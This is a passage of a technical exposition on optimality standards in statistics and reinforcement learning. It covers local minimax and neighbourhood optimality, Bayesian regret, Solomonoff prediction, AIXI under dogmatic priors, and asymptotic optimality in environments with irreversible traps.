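*Local minimax* theory removes this apparent free gain by judging an estimator on its largest error in a small neighbourhood of the true environment. The neighbourhood shrinks as the sample grows, at about the same rate as the smallest difference between environments that the data can detect. If the true mean is 0 and we have 10,000 measurements, the neighbourhood might include every mean within five standard errors, or 0.05. The worst squared error of "always 0" is then 0.0025, compared with 0.0001 for the sample average. With a radius of one standard error, the two errors would be equal, so the neighbourhood must be larger than that to show that "always 0" is worse.

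*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) uses a benchmark of this kind for optimisation with uncertain data. The competing rules may depend on the centre of the neighbourhood, but not on where the truth lies within it. The paper calls meeting this benchmark "instance optimality". This is a much weaker requirement than the definition that no learner can satisfy, which lets a competitor depend on the exact environment.

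A benchmark can also use a single well-chosen neighbour. In *Local Minimax Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) study how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function from T noisy measurements of its slope. For each function f, they choose the alternative g that makes the task hardest for an algorithm designed to work on just f and g. The benchmark for f is the best achievable error on this pair.

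The benchmark depends on how flat the function is near its lowest point. For the function |x|^k/k, the benchmark error after T measurements is of order T^(−1/(2(k−1))). With 10,000 measurements and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for k = 2, 0.1 for k = 3 and 0.0001 for k = 1.5. In one dimension, a noisy version of binary search comes within a logarithmic factor of the benchmark without knowing k.

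Zhu and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm's error on f is a small fraction δ of the benchmark, its error on some slightly tilted version of f must exceed the usual level. For k = 2, the excess is a factor of order √ln(1/δ). An algorithm could therefore get lucky on f, with an error a million times smaller than the benchmark, while its error on the tilted version is as little as about 4 times the usual level, again ignoring constants.

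These results hold for large T. *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (2026) proves a local minimax lower bound for a given sample size n, over problems whose solutions lie within order 1/√n of the original problem's solution. The paper's algorithm matches this bound up to a constant factor once n is large enough.

A similar definition works for sorting algorithms. Suppose a carpenter has 1,000 nuts and 1,000 bolts of different sizes, and can compare only a nut with a bolt. Every nut is smaller than every bolt, except for one nut that is larger than one bolt. Someone who knew the exceptional pair could prove the order with 1,999 comparisons, but an algorithm that has to find it needs on the order of a million. *On Instance-Optimal Algorithms for a Generalization of Nuts and Bolts* therefore requires competitors to be correct on all rearrangements of the same problem and on problems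 that differ by one reversed comparison, and judges them by the most comparisons they need on any problem in this set. The paper's algorithm comes within a factor of order (ln n)³ of the best competitor.

### Neighbourhood optimality

Dang and colleagues propose a stricter definition for estimating a mean. For each distribution p, choose a neighbourhood N(p), the set of other distributions on which a competitor at p must also do well. Then choose a function ε that assigns an error limit to every distribution. This function is a *neighbourhood Pareto bound* if there is no distribution p for which some estimator can do both of the following, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

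- keep its error within ε(q) on every q in N(p);
- have an error strictly below ε(p) on p itself.

An estimator is *neighbourhood optimal* if, for some such ε and some constant κ, its error is at most κε(p) on every p. (The full definition also allows a constant factor in the sample size.)

If every neighbourhood is empty, a competitor at p is judged only on p, so it can always output p's mean. The limit ε must then be zero everywhere, which is the unattainable form of instance optimality. If every neighbourhood contains all distributions and κ = 1, the definition becomes admissibility, which the estimator that always outputs 7 satisfies. Enlarging the neighbourhoods means competitors are judged on more distributions, which makes optimality easier to achieve.

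Dang and colleagues choose neighbourhoods between these extremes. A neighbour q must be hard to distinguish from p with n measurements, and its density must be at most twice that of p everywhere. Its mean must differ from p's by no more than roughly the error expected when estimating p, and q must not be much harder to estimate than p.

This choice excludes the constant 7. Take a normal distribution with mean 1,007 and variance 1, and suppose the expected error is about 0.1, so that every neighbour has a mean within 0.1 of 1,007. The constant 7 is wrong by 1,000 on this distribution. If it were neighbourhood optimal with κ = 100, the limit ε would have to be at least 10 on this distribution and about 10 on its neighbours. But an estimator that always outputs 1,007 has no error on this distribution and an error of at most 0.1 on the neighbours. These errors are far below those limits, so ε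 is not a neighbourhood Pareto bound. For larger values of κ, the same argument works with a mean further from 7.

The *median-of-means* estimator satisfies the definition, up to constant factors. It divides the measurements into groups, averages each group and reports the median of these averages, so a few extreme values can't spoil the result. For δ = 1%, it uses about 21 groups. With 2,100 measurements, the error is at most about 0.30 standard deviations plus a correction for extreme values. Both terms depend on a trimmed version of the distribution, which leaves out the 0.1% of probability furthest from the mean.

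Trimming lets the guarantee reward some easy cases. Suppose a source has a standard deviation of 0.1, except that once in a million draws it produces a value of about 1,000. These rare values raise the overall standard deviation to about 1 but shift the mean by only 0.001. With 2,100 measurements, the error limit is about 0.03, instead of the 0.30 calculated from the overall standard deviation. This advantage disappears once the sample is large enough to contain the rare values.

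In general, no reasonable estimator can do much better. For every distribution with a finite mean, Dang and colleagues construct a neighbour that n measurements can't reliably distinguish from it, although the two means differ by at least 1/32 of the expected error. An estimator that is much more accurate on one must therefore be less accurate on the other. The constants are loose, and Dang and colleagues note that median-of-means is not recommended in practice because of its large variance. Whether an estimator can be neighbourhood optimal without a constant factor is an open question.

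They conclude that larger gains require further assumptions about the distribution, such as symmetry. *Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries* (2026) gives an example for the task of finding a distribution's centre. With n measurements, one estimator's error shrinks like 1/√n for a normal distribution but like 1/n for a uniform one, whose sharp edges reveal its centre. In simulations with up to 65,536 measurements, the fitted exponents were 0.504 and 1.003, close to the theoretical 0.5 and 1.

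Dang and colleagues object to local minimax definitions because a badly chosen neighbourhood can justify absurdly large errors. Let q be a normal distribution, and let its only neighbour, q′, be the same distribution with a minute amount of probability moved so far away that the mean rises by a million. No estimator can reliably distinguish q from q′, so none can guarantee an error below 500,000 on both. Under the local minimax standard, an error of 500,000 on q is therefore acceptable, even though q is a normal distribution whose mean is easy to estimate.

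A neighbourhood Pareto bound does not allow this, because each distribution has to meet its own limit. Suppose the limit is 500,000 for q and half the tiny shift for p. An estimator that always outputs 0 has no error on p and an error of only the tiny shift on q. It beats both limits in the neighbourhood of p, so the definition rules them out. The definition still depends on a sensible choice of neighbourhoods, but it is harder to abuse.

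### When the amount of data is fixed

The Lai–Robbins standard is attainable partly because a bandit policy can keep collecting evidence. A similar guarantee looks less attainable when a policy must name the best arm after a fixed number of pulls. *Open Problem* (2023) asks whether one algorithm could be the best in every environment in this setting, and suggests that the class of competitors may need a stricter condition than consistency. One proposal is to admit only algorithms that never do worse than dividing the pulls equally among the arms.

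*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves that with three or more arms, no algorithm can match the best fixed division of the pulls in every environment, where the best division is the one somebody who knew the means would choose. If an algorithm's probability of error goes to zero in all environments, then in some environment it shrinks at a slower exponential rate than it would under the best division. The algorithm's rate there is at most about 85% of the best division's rate with three arms and 55% with ten. This is because different environments call for heavy sampling of different arms, and no single plan can suit them all before the data show which environment is the real one.

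By contrast, a single algorithm can be asymptotically optimal in every environment if it may run until it reaches a stated confidence level. It is compared only with algorithms that keep their probability of error below the same δ in all environments. This uniform requirement excludes specialists more effectively than a condition on long-run behavior.

An agent that learns from a fixed record can't choose its data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a learner that receives a set of past pulls and must pick one arm. They compare it only with algorithms whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum, which excludes "always arm 1". They prove that, even with this restriction, no algorithm's regret stays within a constant factor of the best competitor's in every environment.

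Their construction uses competitors that lean slightly towards one arm. Suppose each arm has 100 recorded pulls with variance 1, and the true gap is 0.3. A neutral rule picks the arm with the higher average and is wrong about 1.7% of the time. A rule that picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is at least 0.2 higher is wrong only 0.02% of the time if arm 1 is better. The leaning rule's worst-case regret over all gaps is about 0.10, compared with 0.024 for the neutral rule, and both shrink like 1/√n. The leaning rule therefore still counts as an admissible competitor under Xiao and colleagues' definition, with a factor of about 4.

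Its mirror image leans towards arm 2 and does equally well if arm 2 is better. No algorithm can match both, because the neutral rule minimises the larger of the two probabilities of error. For every algorithm, there is therefore an environment, out of these two, in which it is at least 80 times as likely to be wrong as the rule that leans towards the better arm. With 400 pulls of each arm and the lean reduced to 0.1, the factor exceeds 1,400, and it increases without limit as the record grows.

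A consistent bandit policy can't gain as much by favoring one arm as a policy in the batch problem can, because most of its regret comes from the pulls it needs to rule out the other arm. In the batch problem, exploration adds no regret. All the regret comes from wrong choices, and slightly favoring one arm can make those exponentially less likely.

Worst-case regret is not enough to choose between algorithms either. Xiao and colleagues compare a pessimistic rule, which subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each arm's average, with an optimistic rule, which adds it, and a neutral one. All three are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. The pessimistic rule does well if the record contains many pulls of a good arm, while the optimistic rule does well if it contains many pulls of every bad arm.

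Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism by weighting each environment by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value. Relative to this difficulty, the pessimistic rule's regret is within a factor of order √ln n of the best possible, and the other two rules can do much worse. Suppose also that a record covers five of ten arms thoroughly and hardly covers the rest, with every set of five equally likely to be the well-covered one. Then the probability is at least 99.6% that the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic rule. But a record that covers only the bad arms favours optimism, so the case for pessimism depends on how likely such records are.

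## Does weighting environments by a prior solve the problem?

The choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic rule depends on which environments are likely. A prior makes this explicit through its weights w(ν), which add up to 1. It turns a policy's list of regrets into a single number, the *Bayesian regret*:

BR(π) = Σ w(ν) R(π, ν), summed over all environments ν in the class.

A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no other policy has a lower Bayesian regret. Unlike perfection in every environment, this standard is attainable, and it usually excludes constant policies. With equal weights on environments A and B, "always arm 1" has a Bayesian regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds, while the running tally has at most 2.5.

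Even a very lopsided prior need not favour the constant policy. Suppose A has weight 0.999 and B has weight 0.001. Each step of the tally towards B makes B 1.5 times as likely relative to A, so it takes 18 steps to outweigh odds of 999 to 1. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore pulls arm 2 whenever the tally is at least 18 steps towards B, and arm 1 otherwise. In B, the tally is below 18 steps for about 100 rounds, about 90 of which are due to the lopsided prior, and the regret is about 20. In A, the regret is about 0.002. The Bayesian regret is about 0.022, compared with 0.2 for "always arm 1".

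### From the average to a single environment

Regret is never negative, so no term in the sum can exceed the total. If the Bayesian regret is at most r, then w(ν)R(π, ν) ≤ r, and hence

R(π, ν) ≤ r / w(ν).

With the lopsided prior, r is 0.022 and B has weight 0.001, so regret in B is at most 22, close to the true value of 20.

The bound is useless for environments with very little weight. Suppose regret ranges from 0 to 1 and a policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.001. For an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the bound is 0.001 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1,049, but regret can't exceed 1. The policy could fail completely in a thousand environments of this weight and still have a Bayesian regret below 0.001. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in each of them, the Bayesian regret would have to be below about one ten-millionth.

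For a finite class of N equally weighted environments, the bound r/w equals Nr in every environment, so the guarantee is uniform. In an infinite class, the weights must approach zero, so r/w has no upper limit and the guarantee is per-environment. It is still more informative than "good eventually", because anyone who knows the prior and r can calculate the bound for each environment in advance.

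A prior also gives an answer for classes that have no useful uniform bound, though not always a reassuring one. In the earlier class, arm 1 always pays 0.6 and arm 2 pays 1, but only after k tries. Suppose the environment with delay k has weight 2⁻ᵏ and the game lasts 100 rounds. The first try of arm 2 always fails. After that, until arm 2 pays, each further try has an even chance of paying, so trying it again is worthwhile in every round but the last. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore "always arm 2", except that it pulls arm 1 in the last round if arm 2 has never paid.

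This policy has no regret if k is 40 or less, and its Bayesian regret is about two trillionths. But if k is 100, its regret is 59.4 out of a possible 60. A nearly constant policy is optimal here because the environments in which it fails have almost no weight. A prior with nearly all its weight on delays above 100 would make "always arm 1" nearly optimal.

### When Bayesian regret vanishes

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem for a countable class of environments, where each environment has positive prior weight and regret lies between 0 and 1. As the agent cares about a longer and longer future, its Bayesian regret approaches zero if and only if its regret approaches zero in each environment.

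If the Bayesian regret r goes to zero, so does the regret in each environment with fixed weight w, because it is at most r/w. For the converse, some finite list of environments together has 99% of the weight. If regret vanishes in each environment, it eventually falls below 1% in all those on the list, and the remaining environments add at most 1%. The Bayesian regret is then below 2%, and the same argument works for any smaller percentage.

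So if any family of policies learns the class, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior that excludes no environment learn it too, because their Bayesian regret is at least as low. But in the two-armed bandit, a delayed learner also passes this test, however long its delay, so a numerical bound is needed to rule out long delays.

### Solomonoff's error bound

In prediction, the prior can supply such a bound. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting sequences with a prior over computer programs. His method uses a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). To predict the next bit of a sequence, it adds up the weights of the programs that have been right so far and chooses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight.

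Every error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least that much. The total starts at 1 or less, so after m errors it is at most 2^(−m). But the program that generates the sequence is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ), so m can't exceed ℓ. Leike gives a looser limit of about 1.4ℓ, which follows from a theorem that also covers random sequences. For a 1,000-bit program, Leike's limit is about 1,400 errors over an infinite sequence.

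The limit excludes constant predictors and those that start learning too late. Suppose a 50-bit program prints ones forever. The looser limit allows about 70 errors on this sequence. A predictor that always answers 0 makes infinitely many errors, and one that answers 0 for the first 100 bits before it starts to learn makes at least 100.

A low weight also raises this limit much less than it raises the r/w bound. A program of weight 2⁻²⁰ is 20 bits long, so the limit is about 28 errors, whereas dividing by the weight would multiply r by about a million.

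### Nonuniform learnability

Learning from labelled examples has a similar guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a class of rules *nonuniformly learnable* if a single learner can do about as well as any rule h in the class, with a sample size m(ε, δ, h) that may depend on h but not on the distribution of examples. In PAC learning, the sample size can't depend on h either.

For example, suppose a rule labels each number by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree n have VC dimension n + 1, so the class of rules for each degree is PAC learnable. The class for all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable, but it is nonuniformly learnable.

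The method, *structural risk minimisation*, divides the class into subclasses, such as the polynomials of each degree, and gives subclass n a weight w(n), with weights that add up to at most 1. A union bound then gives each subclass a share w(n)δ of the permitted failure probability, so subclasses with lower weights have wider margins of error. The learner picks the rule with the smallest sum of sample error and margin. If subclass n has VC dimension n, not knowing the right subclass increases the data needed by an amount that grows only like the logarithm of n.

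The weights can also apply to individual rules. If a fixed language describes rule h in |h| bits, and no description is the beginning of another, we can give h a weight of 2^(−|h|). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 7 percentage points for a 100-bit rule, 22 for a 1,000-bit rule and 71 for a 10,000-bit rule. The 10,000-bit rule needs about 965,000 examples to reach a margin of 7 points.

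Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the choice of language is arbitrary, which weakens the bound's apparent case for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. One language might describe a rule in 3 bits and another might need 100,000. The bound holds in both if we choose the language before seeing the data. Choosing a language in advance is a weaker version of committing to a single rule in advance.

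The guarantee becomes much weaker if the sample size may also depend on the distribution of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this *consistency*, a term that has a different meaning in bandit theory. Even the predictor that only memorises its sample of papayas is consistent if there are countably many possible papayas.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea of a prior over programs from prediction to action. In 2007 they proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

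Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the standard version, w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on a chosen universal machine.

A policy with the highest intelligence also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the two add up to the same total for every policy. AIXI is such a policy by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. This property is stronger than Pareto optimality, but it depends on the prior.

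### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how much the result can depend on the prior. For any policy π that a computer can follow, they construct a copy of each environment ν. The copy behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but the first deviation leads to a *trap*, a state of permanently low reward that the agent can't leave. Here that reward is zero. The *dogmatic prior* moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy.

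Four environments are enough to see the effect. Let π be "always arm 1" and let ε be 0.01. Environments A and B have weight 0.005 each, and their copies, A-with-trap and B-with-trap, have weight 0.495 each.

Suppose the agent is in environment B, where arm 1 wins 40% of the time and arm 2 wins 60%. It starts with arm 1 and soon learns that it is in either B or B-with-trap. Arm 1 wins equally often in both, so pulling it leaves the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the trap. Switching to arm 2 has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 per round, compared with 0.4 for staying. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls arm 1 forever, as the lucky constant policy does, and has a regret of 200 over 1,000 rounds.

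The agent's Bayesian regret is nevertheless small. "Always arm 1" is the best policy in A and in both environments with traps, so only B contributes, adding 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001 per round. Dividing this by B's weight gives 0.2, exactly the regret in B, so the r/w bound can't be improved in general.

The proof for all computable environments uses the same comparison. After the agent deviates from π, every copy with a trap gives zero reward, and the ordinary environments, whose total weight is ε, give a reward of at most 1 per round. The agent can therefore expect at most ε from deviating. Whenever it expects more than ε from following π, π's action is the only optimal one.

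The dogmatic prior gives every environment a positive weight, so *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* would call it "non-dogmatic". Its effect doesn't contradict the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class, because a class with such traps is not learnable. A policy has to try arm 2 at some point to do well in B, but trying it even once prevents the policy from doing well in B-with-trap.

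The agent does learn about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward becomes accurate with any universal prior. But AIXI can still perform very poorly. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy π gets only every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, whereas tossing a coin would get half. If the agent cares only about the next reward, no trap can deter it, and AIXI succeeds at this task.

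### Making "do nothing" intelligent

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some universal prior makes the policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence almost as high as possible.

The proof relies on later rewards counting for less. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 459 rounds have more than 99% of the total weight. Only finitely many histories can occur in those rounds, so we can choose ε small enough that the expected reward of "do nothing" is always above ε. The agent that is optimal under the dogmatic prior then does nothing for 459 rounds. Whatever happens later, its score is within 0.01 of the score of "do nothing". Since this agent has the maximum score under that prior, "do nothing" is within 0.01 of the maximum.

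Conversely, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if we build it with a suitable dogmatic prior and measure its intelligence with an ordinary one. We can also give an unchanged AIXI a low score by changing the measure. Suppose 99% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

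Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime, which makes every policy Bayes-optimal. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so no choice affects the expected reward. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", because its optimality depends on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a case where AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour.

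### Why a bad machine does less harm in prediction

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on a universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different machines lead to different priors and predictions, so no single prior is objective. It adds that the priors converge as the data accumulate.

The choice of universal machine matters less here because of the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs by first reading a translation program of fixed length. A translator of c bits makes every program at most c bits longer, so it raises the limit on errors by at most 1.4c. Leike warns that this constant can be large. A million-bit translator could raise the limit by up to 1.4 million errors, but the limit would still be finite for every computable sequence.

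For ε = 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run an ordinary machine's programs with a translator of only 7 bits, because 2⁻⁷ is less than 0.01. In prediction, 7 extra bits can add about 10 errors, but in environment B, an agent with this prior loses 0.2 in every round forever.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so if a false hypothesis leads to errors, the predictor keeps getting evidence against it. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. If a false hypothesis makes it avoid an action, it never gets the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. Favouring one arm in a bandit reduces reward for the same reason.

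Thompson sampling lies between these extremes in simple bandits, because it sometimes tries actions that are probably worse. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) reports simulations with two actions, in which the true model has prior weight p and most of the prior favours the wrong action. Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew in proportion to √(1/p). *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a corresponding bound of order √(T/p) for T rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 1,000 when p = 0.01 and 10,000 when p = 0.0001, which is the most an agent could lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

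### Would a natural prior help?

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so one reply is to allow only natural machines, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require short translators in both directions between a candidate and some reference machine. But the choice of reference machine is arbitrary, and the test may not exclude the dogmatic prior. In the example above, the translator in one direction needs only 7 bits. The length of the other depends mainly on the length of the favoured policy's description, which is very short for "do nothing". Markus Müller tried to derive a natural distribution over machines from how easily they simulate one another, but found that no such distribution exists.

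A more promising argument appeals to symmetry. For each environment that punishes a deviation from "do nothing", there is an equally simple one that rewards it. A machine that treats the two alike would give them similar weights, and their effects on the agent's choice should roughly cancel out. This makes extreme dogmatism look like an artefact of the construction. (Whether a prior that suits the real world would be more than a coincidence is a separate dispute.)

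But a natural prior can't make AIXI learn in every computable environment. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau that applies to every universal prior. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of ½ per round, while exploring gives nothing for a long time. AIXI eventually stops exploring because the expected benefit is too small. Some other computable environment is identical up to that point, but further exploration there leads to a reward of 1 per round. AIXI never discovers this because it has stopped exploring, so its shortfall stays at ½ forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

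### Reachable states and longer horizons

Restricting the class of environments gives a firmer guarantee. In an *ergodic* Markov decision process, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. Suppose the class contains only such environments, each with finitely many states, and the agent plans over an ever longer horizon. Then the Bayes-optimal policy approaches optimal behaviour in all of them, for any prior that gives each one a positive weight.

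The horizon has to grow because the risk of a long but temporary punishment can deter an agent with a fixed horizon. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.4 per round. The agent is 99% sure that trying arm 2 would stop all reward for 1,000 rounds, after which it could go back to arm 1. Otherwise, arm 2 gives 0.6 per round. Trying arm 2 has an expected loss of 0.99 × 400 = 396 and an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per round of the horizon, so it is worthwhile only if the agent looks ahead at least about 200,000 rounds. With a fixed horizon of 100,000 rounds, the agent would never try arm 2. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent whose horizon stays bounded can remain stuck in this way, even in ergodic environments.

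### Adding exploration

Another approach is to make the agent explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy does. *BayesExp*, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores for a whole planning horizon when it expects to learn more than a set amount, and otherwise follows the Bayes-optimal policy. If the horizon grows slowly enough, the agent's average shortfall approaches zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that the actions involved are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

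Leike proves a similar result for a form of Thompson sampling that picks an environment at random instead of an arm, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In the four-environment example, once the agent has ruled out A and its copy, it picks B 1% of the time, so it needs about 100 picks on average before it tries arm 2 and discovers that there is no trap. If it follows each pick for 50 rounds, it loses about 1,000 in reward because of the delay. With ε = 2⁻²⁰, it would need about a million picks. If the true environment is B-with-trap, the agent still eventually picks B, and gets no reward from then on.

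In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave exploration to one or more trusted *mentors*, which can be people or other policies. At random times, the agent lets a mentor act for a while and learns from the results. The agent starts such a period in round t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000.

Their guarantee bounds the squared shortfall, summed over T rounds, relative to the best mentor with enough weight. The prior affects this bound only through ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment, and the largest term containing ln(1/w) grows like T^(2/3) ln(1/w). For w = 2⁻²⁰, ln(1/w) is about 14, whereas 1/w is about a million. The bound therefore depends on the prior only logarithmically, as in prediction, but the standard of comparison is lower. If "always arm 1" is the only mentor, an agent that always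 pulls arm 1 has no shortfall in environment B.

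## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Most of the regret bounds so far depend on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. A wrong pull in the two-armed bandit loses 0.2 on average, and the agent can pull the other arm in the next round. An agent that enters a trap cannot recover, and in some classes of environments with traps no policy can meet a useful uniform bound.

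### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other gives 0. The first press is final, and the agent has no way to tell which button is which. The good button is the left one in environment L and the right one in environment R. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

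As in the bandit, each environment has an optimal constant policy. But the agent can't use evidence here, because it has none before its first press and can't act on any it gets afterwards. If a policy's first press is left with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T in L and pT in R. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, which is half the maximum. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected regret of exactly T/2 in both environments, which is the lowest worst case any policy can achieve.

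In the bandit, the running tally met a regret limit of 14 and "always arm 1" did not. With the buttons, no policy meets a limit below T/2, and only the coin toss, which learns nothing, meets a limit of T/2. Weaker standards cannot be met either. Every policy has an average regret of at least ½ in one of the environments, however long the game lasts, so none is "good eventually". No policy satisfies a PAC bound for any δ below ½.

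Given a prior over this class, we can still choose an optimal policy. If L has weight 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy is to always press left, which is a constant policy that will probably be lucky. Its Bayesian regret is T/10, but its regret in R is T.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

One response is to ignore losses that the agent can no longer do anything about. *Asymptotic optimality*, as Lattimore and Hutter define it, does this by comparing the agent with the best policy that starts from the agent's current position. Let hₜ be the history that the agent has produced by round t. Let V(hₜ) be its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

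V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n rounds goes to zero as n grows. The weak form allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of rounds they take up goes to zero.

In the bandit, "always arm 1" fails both tests of asymptotic optimality, because the gap in environment B stays at 0.2 forever. With the two buttons, every policy passes both tests, although the regret criterion excludes them all. After the first press all policies earn the same, so the gap is zero even for an agent that has just pressed the wrong button. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and say this seems unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

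However, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, for any computable discounting. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. When an agent starts a run of three downs, its value is at most 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the best policy. A strongly optimal agent can therefore start only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second environment is identical until the last of these runs ends, but from then on three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. Always choosing down then has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, but the agent never makes the run that would reveal this, so its value stays at or below 0.5.

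The 2011 paper proves two further negative results. No computable policy is even weakly optimal, because for each one, some environment runs a copy of the policy and rewards only different actions. And for one very far-sighted way of discounting, no policy at all is weakly optimal. In round t, this discounting gives the rounds up to 2t as much total weight as all the rounds after that. Testing a long-term possibility then takes about as many rounds as have already passed. If the agent keeps running such tests, its average performance suffers, but if it stops, it may miss an environment where the next test would have led to higher rewards.

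The weak form is achievable under ordinary geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In round n, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, or about 14 bursts in the first million rounds. The bursts slowly get longer, so they eventually cover any fixed planning horizon. No computer could run this agent, because finding the first environment that fits is not computable.

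Randomness also offers a way around the first impossibility result. Suppose the agent in the example chooses down in round t with probability t^(−1/3), independently each time. This probability goes to zero, so the agent's value approaches 0.5. But three downs in a row starting in round t have probability about 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so such runs keep happening forever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that a randomised agent called Inq achieves the strong form in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn.

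*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves a related result, that the expected gap goes to zero under Thompson sampling. The paper also warns that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore traps, in case they contain "hidden treasure".

### Trying everything, dangers included

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every plan a computer could follow infinitely often. Suppose the agent carries out one such plan in that situation five times and then never again. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its history is the same in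 both environments. In the second environment, it passes up the maximum reward every time the situation recurs, which contradicts its optimality.

The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach the maximum. They add that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

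Some of the plans will be dangerous. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 37% and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.004%. With infinitely many attempts, destruction is certain. The theorem states that, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to cause it with more than a negligible probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe its becoming inaccessible as incapacitation. They concede that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated, but a person or an autopilot would have to lose many abilities before becoming unable to self-destruct. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of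 all rounds.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. It is therefore better as an argument against that requirement than as a forecast about any particular learner. One of its authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

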